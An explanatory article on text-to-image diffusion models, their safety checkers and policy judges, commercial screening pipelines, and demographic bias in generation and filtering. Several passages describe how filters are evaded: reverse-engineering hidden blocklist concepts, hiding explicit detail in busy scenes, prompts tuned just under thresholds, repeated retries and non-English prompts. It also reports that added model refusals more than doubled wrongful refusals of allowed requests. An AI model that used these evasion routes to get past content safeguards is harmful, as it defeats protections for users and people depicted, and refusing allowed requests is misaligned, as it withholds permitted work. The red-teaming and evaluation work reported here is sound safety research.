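# Safety filtering and bias mitigation in text-to-image diffusion models

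## How does a text-to-image diffusion model work?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image from a written prompt. It starts with random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion popularized the technique in 2022, and later models include FLUX, Qwen-Image and Z-Image. These models learn from very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, and they pick up whatever those collections contain. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces both explicit imagery and stereotyped pictures of people to the training data, and notes that explicit images can appear even when the user did not ask for them.

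Safety filtering is meant to keep explicit content (nudity and sexual imagery) from reaching users. Bias mitigation is meant to reduce demographic bias, a skew in the perceived gender, race, skin tone or age of the people shown when the prompt doesn't specify these traits. Each method for doing either acts on a specific part of the model or the software around it.

### One prompt from start to finish

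The software first splits a prompt, such as "a portrait of a dentist", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder, a network that other researchers have usually trained beforehand, then turns each token into an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the token's content. This prompt doesn't specify the dentist's age, sex or race, but the finished portrait will have to show a particular person.

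Next the software generates a grid of random numbers. In most current models this grid stands for a compressed version of a picture, called the latent, rather than its pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this arrangement to reduce computation, and Stable Diffusion grew out of that work. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen team, Alibaba, 2026) describes a compressor that shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 16 and keeps 64 numbers at each remaining position, so a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels, about 3.1 million colour values, becomes a latent of about 262,000 numbers.

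Next, the denoiser network takes in the noisy latent, the current noise level and the prompt's embeddings, and estimates which part of the latent is noise. The software removes some of the estimated noise and runs the denoiser again on what is left. Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40 such steps, or 4 in a faster version trained to imitate the slower one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) states that the early steps set the global structure and the later ones add fine detail, so the pose of the dentist's head and shoulders takes shape well before the weave of the white coat.

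A decoder then converts the clean latent into pixels in a single pass. An ordinary safety checker, which classifies finished images, can inspect the picture only after this step. Running the same prompt again with fresh noise produces a picture of a different dentist.

### What the training objective asks for

To train the denoiser, developers take an image with a caption, compress it, add a known amount of noise and have the network estimate that noise. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

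$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\,\right],\qquad z_t=\alpha_t z_0+\sigma_t\,\epsilon .$$

Here $z_0$ is the latent of the training image, $\epsilon$ is the random noise, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much of each goes into the mixture $z_t$ at noise level $t$. The symbol $c$ stands for the caption's embeddings, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise estimated by a denoiser with weights $\theta$. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared errors over all the numbers in the latent, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, captions, noise and noise levels.

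This formula has no term for decency or balance. The loss is lowest when the network reproduces the mix of training images that goes with each caption. If 80 percent of the training portraits with "dentist" in the caption showed men, a perfectly trained denoiser would produce men about 80 percent of the time for that prompt, so skewed output can result from training that worked as intended.

Flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3 estimate a velocity instead of the noise. The velocity is the direction from image to noise along a straight path. Lai and colleagues show that the two training objectives are equivalent up to weighting and a change of variables.

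### Guidance

A denoiser that merely follows its training often matches the prompt too loosely for users' taste. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance. During training the developers leave out the caption at random, typically for one example in ten, so that the same network also learns to denoise without a prompt. When it makes an image, the software runs the denoiser both ways and exaggerates the difference:

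$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, $w$ is the guidance strength and $\hat\epsilon$ is the noise estimate the software uses. With $w=0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $w=1$ the result is the plain estimate for the prompt. With $w$ above 1, the result goes beyond that estimate. If one entry of the estimate is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a strength of 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.7.

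Lai and colleagues note that strengths above 1 tie the image more closely to the prompt but typically reduce diversity. For the dentist, this could mean fewer kinds of dentist and a more lopsided mix than the 80 percent in the training data. The same formula can also steer an image away from an unwanted concept if a description of that concept replaces the empty prompt. The difference in the brackets then points away from the concept, and several safety methods build on this.

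### Embeddings, cosine similarity and CLIP

Embeddings are useful for filtering as well as generation because software can compare them. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but this example uses two. The caption "a portrait of a dentist" has the embedding (3, 4), a photograph of a dentist has (4, 3), and a photograph of a beach has (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The caption's similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 with the dentist photograph and (12 − 12) / 25 = 0 with the beach photograph.

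Text and image embeddings are comparable only if the two encoders have been trained to produce similar embeddings for matching text and images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is such a pair of encoders. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained both encoders together in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training, which requires no hand labeling of the images, raises the cosine similarity of the true pairs in each batch and lowers that of the more than one billion mismatched pairs.

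CLIP can measure how well a picture fits a phrase. To classify a photograph, a program embeds the photograph and the name of each category, then picks the category with the nearest embedding. The safety checker that ships with Stable Diffusion similarly compares images with 17 stored concepts. CLIP is also used to clean data and reduce bias, which is a little awkward because its own training texts came from the web. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) use CLIP in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* but caution that it can have biases of its own.

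The text half of CLIP also served as the text encoder in the first Stable Diffusion models. Google's Imagen used T5, a language model trained only on text. Stable Diffusion 3 combines T5 with two CLIP encoders, and FLUX.1 combines it with one. The newest models tend to use large language models. FLUX.2 uses Mistral or Qwen, depending on the version, and Qwen-Image-2.0 uses Qwen3-VL, which also processes images. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder jointly with the denoiser, but developers now normally use a pretrained one and freeze it, leaving its weights unchanged. The image model therefore inherits any associations the encoder has between "dentist" and a kind of person.

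The denoiser seems to need mostly word meanings and word order from the text encoder, and to work out the grammar by itself. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each word's embedding with an average of that word's embeddings at the same position in unrelated sentences, which removed everything the embedding had carried about the rest of the prompt. A vision-language model rated the images from Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 about as good and as faithful to the prompt as before. The text encoder can still carry bias, because an averaged embedding of "dentist" retains whatever the encoder associates with dentists in general. The experiment scored things like counting, colours and positions, and did not examine who appeared in the pictures. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a more sophisticated text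 encoder will change the pictures as much as its size suggests.

### Five places to intervene

To change the output, a developer can modify the training data, the text encoder, the denoiser's weights, the sampling process, or the checks on the prompt and output.

Developers differ widely in how they filter training data. The Qwen team passes its raw images through eight filters before the first stage of training, including one that removes explicit and otherwise inappropriate pictures and one that uses CLIP to discard images that do not match their captions. MOSI.AI took nearly the opposite approach, according to the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026). Its developers removed duplicates and AI-made images, which cut the collection from about 5 billion images to 3 billion, and deliberately filtered no further. For explicit content, they rely on checks that the makers of the source datasets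 had already run. They argue for describing flaws in the caption instead of discarding the image, but the flaws they name are watermarks, blurry faces and compression damage, which are much less serious than explicit content.

The text encoder and the denoiser can both be trained further. Shen and colleagues got a good trade-off between bias and image quality when they adjusted only the text encoder. Concept erasure changes the denoiser's weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept. The denoiser can also be trained on a reward, which is a score for each image. The Qwen team already does this routinely, with rewards for beauty, match to the prompt and portrait quality, but lists none for safety or demographic balance.

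Guidance works during sampling and needs no retraining. In the outermost layer, a prompt filter inspects the request and a safety checker inspects the generated image. Many recent systems also rewrite the prompt. Qwen-Image-2.0 includes a language model to do this, and MOSS-Image uses GPT-6. A rewriter that expands "a portrait of a dentist" into a full paragraph may well specify the sitter's age and sex before the image model runs, so it can introduce or correct a skew.

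Who controls these points depends on how people access the model. In a hosted service, a company runs the model on its own servers and users only send prompts. With an open-weight model, users download the parameters and run the model on their own machines.

| Point | Hosted service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | The developer, though users can train further on images of their own |
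| Text encoder | The company | Users can retrain or replace it |
| Denoiser weights | The company | The developer until release, then anyone with a copy |
| Sampling | The company, which may offer users a few settings | The user |
| Checks on prompt and output | The company | The user, who can switch them off |

The right-hand column describes ordinary users as well as laboratories. *Z-Image* (2025) reports that the fast version of its open-weight model, which has 6 billion parameters, fits on consumer hardware with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. A safety checker that comes with such a model is separate software, so users can remove it and leave the model intact. Protection built into the weights is part of the downloaded model itself, although further training can change those weights.

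Control over a model is often split between companies. A company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model controls everything except the original training. Developers also reuse each other's components. For example, MOSI.AI trained the denoiser of MOSS-Image from scratch but used Qwen's text encoder and FLUX.2's image compressor without changing either.

### One image or many

Explicit content and demographic bias both originate in the training data, and developers can address them at the same five points. They are different kinds of targets for a filter or a training method, however, because explicitness can be judged from a single image. People may disagree about a painting of a nude or a medical illustration, but a safety checker can block either one without information about any other image. A model's unsafe rate is the share of its images that a given classifier flags.

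A skew shows up across a set of images, not in any single one. If a model draws a hundred dentists and all of them are men, each portrait may be unobjectionable, and deleting any one of them doesn't fix the problem. A single image can also be a demeaning caricature, which a per-image check might catch. Small samples can mislead because, if the classifier sorts people into two groups, a perfectly balanced model that makes four portraits will show four people of the same gender one time in eight.

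The same difference matters in training. In the usual set-up that Lamba and colleagues describe, a reward function takes one image and its prompt and returns one number. This suits explicit content, where the developer wants as few bad images as possible. But suppose a developer tries to correct the gender skew in portraits of dentists by scoring women higher. If a share $p$ of the portraits show women, the average reward is $p\,r_w+(1-p)\,r_m$, where $r_w$ and $r_m$ are the scores for women and men. This is linear in $p$, so if $r_w$ is above $r_m$, the average is highest when every dentist is a woman. Equal scores don't push the share in either direction. A penalty for straying from the original model can stop the shift partway, but it will stop at an even split only if somebody has tuned the penalty to the skew for that prompt.

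Shen and colleagues therefore compute their loss over a batch of images. A classifier estimates the group of each face, and the method then calculates which faces would have to change for the batch to match a target distribution with the least alteration. Developers choose the target. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues asked for balance in gender and race but set age at 75 percent young and 25 percent old.

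## How does a safety checker decide to block an image?

The safety checker released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 is a good place to start because its code is public and its decision takes only a few lines of arithmetic. It is now dated, and newer checkers cover more kinds of content and work differently.

### The 2022 Stable Diffusion checker

Nobody had documented the checker, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the procedure from the source code. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into an embedding of 768 numbers. The software also stores 17 embeddings that CLIP's text encoder made from words and short phrases for things the developers wanted to block. The checker calculates the cosine similarity between the image and each of these 17 concepts. Every concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If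 even one similarity is above its threshold, the user gets a black image. (These thresholds look low beside the 0.96 in the dentist example, but with real CLIP embeddings even a good caption scores far below that.)

Before this comparison, the checker compares the image with three "special care" concepts, all of them phrases for depictions of children. If the image is above the threshold for any of these, the checker lowers the other 17 thresholds by 0.01. It therefore blocks an image when

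$$\cos(v,c_i)>\tau_i-a\quad\text{for at least one of the 17 concepts.}$$

Here $v$ is the image's embedding, $c_i$ is the embedding of concept $i$ and $\tau_i$ is its threshold. The adjustment $a$ is 0.01 if the image resembles a special care concept and 0 if it doesn't. The scores in this example are invented:

| Image | Closest sexual concept (threshold 0.19) | Closest special care concept (threshold 0.20) | Threshold after adjustment | Result |
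|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.185 | 0.12 | 0.19 | Shown |
| B | 0.185 | 0.21 | 0.18 | Blocked |
| C | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.18 | Shown |

Images A and B are equally close to the sexual concept, but B also resembles a depiction of a child, so the stricter threshold applies to B. Image C could be an ordinary school photograph. The checker never blocks an image only because it resembles a special care concept.

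### What it missed and what it blocked by mistake

The developers had published the 17 concepts only as embeddings, without the words. Rando and colleagues embedded a long list of candidate words and looked for matches, recovering 15 of the concepts exactly and the other two nearly exactly. All 17 referred to nudity or sex, so violent and gory pictures passed. Even violent pictures of children passed, because the special care step only tightens the thresholds for sexual concepts. Two years later, *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) still showed violent images generated by Stable Diffusion XL, a later and larger model, with the checker switched on.

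The checker can also miss explicit content that takes up only a small part of a busy, otherwise harmless scene. A single embedding represents the whole image, so it mostly reflects the rest of the scene, and its similarity to the sexual concepts can fall below every threshold. Rando and colleagues suggested checking segments of the image separately or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight.

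Newer classifiers have the same weakness to varying degrees. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated 36,000 unsafe images with varied harmless surroundings. Classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini missed between 4.1 and 36 percent of the nude and sexual content. These models don't compare one embedding with a list of stored phrases, so the cosine step can't be the only cause.

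The 2022 checker also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues had Stable Diffusion generate pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 out of 15, though none was explicit. When they substituted Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, an unnamed man or an unnamed woman, it blocked none. Fifteen attempts is a small sample, but a test for nudity shouldn't treat these people differently. CLIP had placed the Trump pictures close to the concept "nsfw" ("not safe for work", meaning explicit), an association nobody designed. The checker also blocked some abstract images.

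The developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the words to minimize users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues thought this a valid point but argued that the disadvantages of secrecy were greater. A company that built an app on Stable Diffusion couldn't tell that it needed its own violence filter, and a hidden list can also conceal censorship. The researchers wanted developers to publish the filter along with its known failures, following the computer security practice of not relying on a secret design for protection.

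The researchers' argument against keeping the concepts secret is the stronger one, because the secrecy protected little and mainly hindered people trying to improve the filter. Their search through the candidate words took about a minute on one graphics card, and the list of concepts turned out to be in a public repository that nobody had linked to. The filter's weakness with small details also doesn't depend on knowing the concepts.

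### Classifiers trained on labeled images

Developers can train a network on images labeled safe or unsafe instead of choosing phrases and thresholds by hand. NudeNet is a nudity classifier trained this way. The MultiHeaded classifier feeds CLIP's image embedding into five small networks, one each for sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. Its developers trained it on only 800 images.

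Researchers compare checkers using a few standard measures. Recall is the share of unsafe images that the checker flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unsafe. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless images that the checker flags. Many papers report only the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is high only when both are high.

*UnsafeBench* (2024) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 images, roughly half from the web and half AI-generated. On sexual images, GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, did best with an F1 of 0.847. The Stable Diffusion checker, a crude filter from 2022 built only to detect sexual images, came second with 0.785, ahead of MultiHeaded at 0.757 and NudeNet at 0.624. But it scored 0.833 on web images and only 0.727 on AI-generated ones, which are what it has to check in practice. Nudity in a painterly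 style and grids of several small pictures often got past it and similar classifiers. MultiHeaded, trained only on AI-generated images, did better on generated images than on real ones.

Hateful images were much harder to classify. Q16, a CLIP-based classifier for morally objectionable pictures, missed 30.6 percent of them and wrongly flagged 16.6 percent of the harmless images in that category. GPT-4V missed only 14.4 percent but wrongly flagged 42.5 percent.

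Some of these errors reflect disagreements among people, so no checker can agree with every annotator. The annotators' agreement was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Judges that apply a written policy

One response to this disagreement is to give the checker both the image and a written policy defining "unsafe". The checker must then be a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) trained such a model to return a rating, a category and a short written reason. The operator can change the policy, for instance to allow nudity in medical teaching material. Google's ShieldGemma 2 works in a similar way, with default policies for sexual, violent and dangerous content. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision is meant for chatbot conversations that include images.

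On the LlavaGuard test set, the larger LlavaGuard model caught 91.4 percent of the unsafe images with a precision of 88.0 percent. GPT-4o caught 56.0 percent, and Llama Guard 3 Vision caught almost none (0.56 percent). Helff and colleagues also asked people to review LlavaGuard's decisions, and the reviewers agreed with 88 percent of them. That figure may be somewhat high, since people who see a verdict first may be inclined to agree with it.

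*ShieldGemma 2* (ShieldGemma Team, Google, 2025) reports a less favorable result for LlavaGuard. On Google's test of sexual images, ShieldGemma 2 had a recall of 89.7 percent and a precision of 87.6 percent. LlavaGuard, given the same written policy, had a higher recall (98.9 percent) but a precision of only 67.2 percent. The team then relabeled part of UnsafeBench according to Google's policies. On the violence policy, LlavaGuard wrongly flagged 59.9 percent of the harmless images, GPT-4o mini 37.5 percent and ShieldGemma 2 4.1 percent. The relabeling had moved so many violent and dangerous images from "unsafe" to "safe" that the team stopped reporting F1 for those two categories. Much of the gap, then, comes from different definitions of violence. LlavaGuard seems to have applied the stricter standard from its training even when given Google's policy.

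*SingGuard* (SingGuard Team, Ant Group, 2026) makes a wider comparison, giving each checker only the image. The table shows F1 scores for some of the models, including Llama Guard 4 (Meta's later version) and two general-purpose models from 2025.

| Checker | Pornography | UnsafeBench | Weapons | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
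| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| SingGuard (4 billion parameters) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision looks useless in LlavaGuard's test but respectable in this table, though only on pornography. LlavaGuard beats ShieldGemma 2 in every column, whereas Google found the reverse. In all three papers, the developer's own model ranks first. SingGuard's training data included the training portion of UnsafeBench, which probably explains some of its lead in that column. A buyer would learn more from testing the models on a few hundred of their own images, labeled under their own policy, than from any of these tables.

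The judges also may not follow the policy they are given very closely. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, had people label about 60 pairs of images under five policies. Each pair was an unsafe image and a copy in which an image editor had replaced only the offending part. The most permissive policy allowed every image, but LlavaGuard's larger model passed only 49 percent of them and ShieldGemma 2 only 45 percent. Averaged over the five policies, both scored below Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model without specialized safety training. The set is small and some of the policies were deliberately odd (the strictest banned pictures of a kiss), but safety training seems to have taught these judges one policy rather than how to apply any policy they are given.

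### Moving the threshold

ShieldGemma 2 doesn't have to give a flat yes or no. The model computes how likely it is to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an image violates the policy, and the software turns this into a score:

$$p=\frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}/T}+\alpha}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}/T}+e^{\ell_{\text{no}}/T}+2\alpha}.$$

$\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ are the logarithms of the likelihoods of "Yes" and "No", and $T$ and $\alpha$ are settings that adjust how extreme the scores are. With $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, likelihoods of 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a score of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The operator sets a threshold, and the checker blocks images that score above it.

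Suppose that five explicit images score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30, and five harmless ones score 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The choice of threshold has these results:

| Threshold | Explicit images blocked | Explicit images missed | Harmless images blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold can correctly separate all ten images without a better classifier, because one harmless image scores higher than two of the explicit ones.

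*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) shows both effects. The researchers ran three classifiers on 143 contemporary artworks that online platforms had censored, and on about 3,000 pornographic images. Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble, flagged 21.5 percent of the artworks, NudeNet flagged 34.7 percent, and OpenNSFW2, a version of a Yahoo model, flagged 47.9 percent. But Private Detector caught only 72.2 percent of the pornography, while the other two caught about 95 percent. Riccio and colleagues conclude that Private Detector is more permissive towards nudity but no better at telling art from pornography. NudeNet flagged fewer artworks than OpenNSFW2 and caught slightly more pornography, so it was the better classifier of the two on these images. These comparisons count every artistic nude as safe, which a service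 for children might not accept.

The right threshold also depends on how rare explicit images are. In Google's test, 39 percent of the images violated the sexual content policy, and the published precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 8 percent. If only 1 image in 100 were explicit, a checker with the same error rates would block about 90 of the 100 explicit images in a set of 10,000, along with about 800 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Roughly nine in ten blocked images would be harmless. The real figure should be lower, because everyday pictures are probably easier to classify than Google's test images. An early example of the problem appears in *DiffusionDB* (2022), a large collection of pictures that people made with Stable Diffusion. A hand check of the classifier it used to mark explicit images found a precision of 0.315, so about two in three flagged images were harmless.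 Recall, corrected for how the sample was drawn, was only about 0.30.

### Offensive words inside a picture

Recent image models can write legible words on signs, shirts and posters, and those words can be slurs. For their benchmark ToxicBench, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, generated pictures containing offensive words with four models and ran three kinds of detector on them. MultiHeaded flagged 16 percent of the pictures from FLUX and 7 percent of those from Stable Diffusion XL. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged 46 percent and 27 percent. It has no concept for insults, and Kumar and colleagues attribute its partial success to CLIP, which associates pictures with text.

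A more direct method is to extract the words with optical character recognition and pass them to a classifier for toxic text. This flagged 91 percent of the FLUX pictures but only 50 percent of the Stable Diffusion XL pictures. Image models often misspell words, and the classifier can miss a slur with one wrong letter that people still recognize. The same classifier had flagged every word in the original prompts, so a prompt filter would have done better here. But some words are offensive only because of the picture around them, and neither a prompt filter nor a text extractor accounts for that.

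A vision-language judge can in principle process the words and the scene together. The ShieldGemma Team treats harm from the combination of text and picture as outside its model's scope. Hateful memes are often harmful because of this combination. In the SingGuard team's comparison, GPT-5.1 reached an F1 of 0.88 on such memes, and Llama Guard 3 Vision reached 0.65.

### Do checkers flag women more often than men?

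*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three classifiers, including the Stable Diffusion safety checker, on more than 20,000 photographs of people. The study treated all the photographs as harmless, so every flag counted as an error. All three classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of people eating or playing sports. They also made more errors on people with lighter skin and on younger people. In an analysis of which pixels contributed most to the errors, women's faces were among the areas identified.

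The widest gap between women and men, 17.9 percentage points, came from a CLIP-based classifier that the organization LAION had released with its web dataset. On 11,685 pictures without people, the same classifier made one mistake, while the Stable Diffusion checker made 131. An operator who tested only on such pictures would have picked the classifier with the widest gender gap.

Commercial tools have made similar errors. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, The Guardian ran a photograph of a pregnant woman's belly through a Microsoft algorithm, which rated the picture sexually suggestive with 90 percent confidence.

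The 17.9-point gap may overstate the bias, because the photographs of women and men weren't matched. The gap was largest on loosely selected web pictures, where the women may be wearing less than the men. Riccio and colleagues made a closer comparison with about 3,000 older and modern artworks from WikiArt, in which everyone is nude. Two of the three classifiers still flagged women more often, by about 3 points. NudeNet flagged 8.3 percent of the female nudes and 5.5 percent of the male ones, and Private Detector flagged 7.7 and 4.5 percent. OpenNSFW2 flagged them at nearly the same rate, 35.0 and 35.7 percent.

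The image model adds a skew of its own. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) describes exposed skin as a recurring feature of generated pictures of women. Even a checker that treated equally revealing pictures alike would therefore probably black out more pictures of women than of men.

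## How do commercial services screen images, and what gets through?

A hosted service can combine a safety checker with other safeguards. It can inspect the request before the model generates an image, and close the accounts of people who keep asking for forbidden images. What gets through then depends on how often each check errs, whether the checks err on the same requests, and how many times a user can try again.

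### Early services

When OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in 2022, the service filtered prompts and refused uploaded photographs with realistic faces, though OpenAI relaxed the rule on faces within months. In 2023, DALL·E 3 put ChatGPT between the user and the image model. ChatGPT could refuse a request or rewrite it as a longer prompt, and OpenAI also used this rewriting to vary the people in the pictures. Microsoft opened DALL·E 3 to the general public through Bing Chat that October. In *The promise, and perils, of generative AI's visual realm*, Lazzaro (2023) judged that week's new image tools imperfect and "ripe for abuse".

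### The checks in a current service

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes a much more elaborate arrangement. (A card for version 2.6 has since appeared on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.) A request goes through these steps:

1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policy. If the request violates the policy, the service refuses it and the image model never runs.
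2. A monitor checks all the text and pictures on their way into the image model. This monitor is a vision-language model that OpenAI trained to reason about the user's intent and the content policy.
3. The image model makes the picture.
4. The same monitor inspects the finished picture, and the user gets it only if it passes.

The first step has changed recently. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card, from April 2026, describes a version in which safety classifiers handled this step instead of a language model.

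OpenAI analyzes an uploaded photograph and the prompt together, because each can be harmless on its own but harmful in combination. For example, whether a request to change someone's clothes in a holiday snapshot is abusive depends on who is in the picture and what the new clothes are. The company considers this check more pressing than before because version 2.5 makes more realistic pictures and could produce more convincing sexual deepfakes (fake images of real people).

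The last layer is enforcement against users. The card mentions wider monitoring and enforcement in general terms, but it describes account suspensions only for people who repeatedly seek help with biological weapons or similar misuse. OpenAI also adds an invisible watermark and standardized metadata to its images. These help people establish later that an image came from an AI model, but they don't block anything.

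Adding layers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two checks each miss 10 bad requests in 100. About 1 in 100 gets past both if the misses are unrelated, but all 10 do if both checks miss the same ones. OpenAI uses one monitor for both inputs and outputs, so it probably misses some of the same requests at both stages, although the finished picture gives it evidence that was not in the prompt.

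### OpenAI's published results

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, so the results don't measure how often ordinary users encounter such images. The table gives the outcomes for Sunburst, one of the two models in version 2.5, as percentages of the prompts in each category.

| Category | Safe image shown | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe image shown, version 2.0 |
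|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 2.07 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 1.93 |
| Extremism | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 | 2.56 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 | 1.51 |
| Political | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 | 2.54 |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 2.45 |
| All prompts | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 | 1.64 |

Prompts in most other categories usually produced a harmless picture, but the service blocked nine out of ten sexual prompts. Almost all the protection against sexual prompts therefore came from the filters. These figures can't be used to estimate how many explicit pictures the image model would have made without the filters, because the blocked column seems to include requests that never reached the model.

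The improvement over version 2.0 is uncertain. The percentages for sexual prompts are consistent with a set of 193, of which version 2.0 failed on four and version 2.5 on one. That difference could easily be due to chance, and OpenAI acknowledges that none of the differences in unsafe images shown is statistically significant. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3 percent. The labels also came from an automated system that can make mistakes. If that system misses the same unsafe images as the monitor, the test will count those images as safe.

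Strict screening also blocks some requests that the policy allows. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers an earlier image generator, reports tests based on thousands of conversations in which testers had tried to get around the safeguards. When the system checked only the prompt and the output, it produced forbidden content in 4.5 percent of the relevant tests and refused 5.9 percent of allowed requests. Letting the chat model refuse as well cut the first figure by about a third, to 2.9 percent, but more than doubled the second, to 14.4 percent.

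The card for version 2.5 has no figure for wrongful refusals, so an outsider can't tell whether a lower failure rate comes from a more accurate monitor or just a stricter one.

### Why determined testers still succeed

A failure rate of half a percent sounds reassuring until somebody tries a hundred times. If every attempt independently had a 0.52 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

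$$1-(1-0.0052)^{100}\approx 0.41.$$

Real attempts aren't independent. A prompt that fails once may fail every time, but people also learn from their failures and adjust, and a fixed set of test prompts doesn't capture this. That may be why OpenAI can find its newer model about as safe as the previous one or safer, while *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026) reported that researchers had got past both companies' nudity blocks and that newer models were apparently more vulnerable. Because people learn from repeated attempts, account enforcement is also more important than its brief treatment in the card suggests, as it is the only layer that limits the number of attempts.

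Some prompts pass a prompt filter and still produce explicit pictures because the filter and the image model are different networks with different training. Developers train a filter on prompts labeled safe or unsafe, perhaps tens of thousands of them. The image model learns from hundreds of millions of captions or more, so it picks up many ways of describing a body that the filter's training examples don't contain. A longer list of blocked words catches some of these prompts, but it can't catch them all without also blocking a great deal of innocent text. Checking the finished picture works better because it doesn't depend on the wording, though an image classifier can miss small explicit details in a busy scene.

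The same mismatch weakens screening in languages other than English. Many of the newest image models use a multilingual language model as their text encoder, so they can follow prompts in dozens of languages. A word list or classifier built mainly from English examples covers far fewer. Using a language model as the prompt filter should narrow the gap, but probably doesn't close it for languages that are rare in safety training. The gap in a commercial service is hard to measure from outside, and OpenAI doesn't break its block rates down by language.

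### Disciplined Diffusion: comparing a prompt with sets of concepts

One common kind of prompt filter works like the 2022 safety checker, but compares its list of unsafe concepts with the prompt instead of the image. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) that this design is easy to defeat. An adversarial prompt only needs to bring its similarity to every listed concept just below the threshold while keeping its meaning. A service that answers each attempt with a plain yes or no helps the attacker find that threshold.

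Their filter instead compares the prompt with a whole neighborhood of harmful examples and a whole neighborhood of harmless ones. The scores in this example are invented, and the ordinary filter blocks anything above 0.80:

| Prompt | Three nearest harmful examples | Three nearest harmless examples | Ordinary filter | Comparison of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded explicit request | 0.78, 0.77, 0.76 (average 0.77) | 0.41, 0.40, 0.36 (average 0.39) | Allows it | Unsafe |
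| Medical illustration | 0.81, 0.60, 0.57 (average 0.66) | 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 (average 0.86) | Blocks it | Safe |

The explicit request narrowly passes the ordinary filter, but it is close to several harmful examples and far from all the harmless ones. The medical prompt is very close to one harmful example, although most of its other neighbors are harmless.

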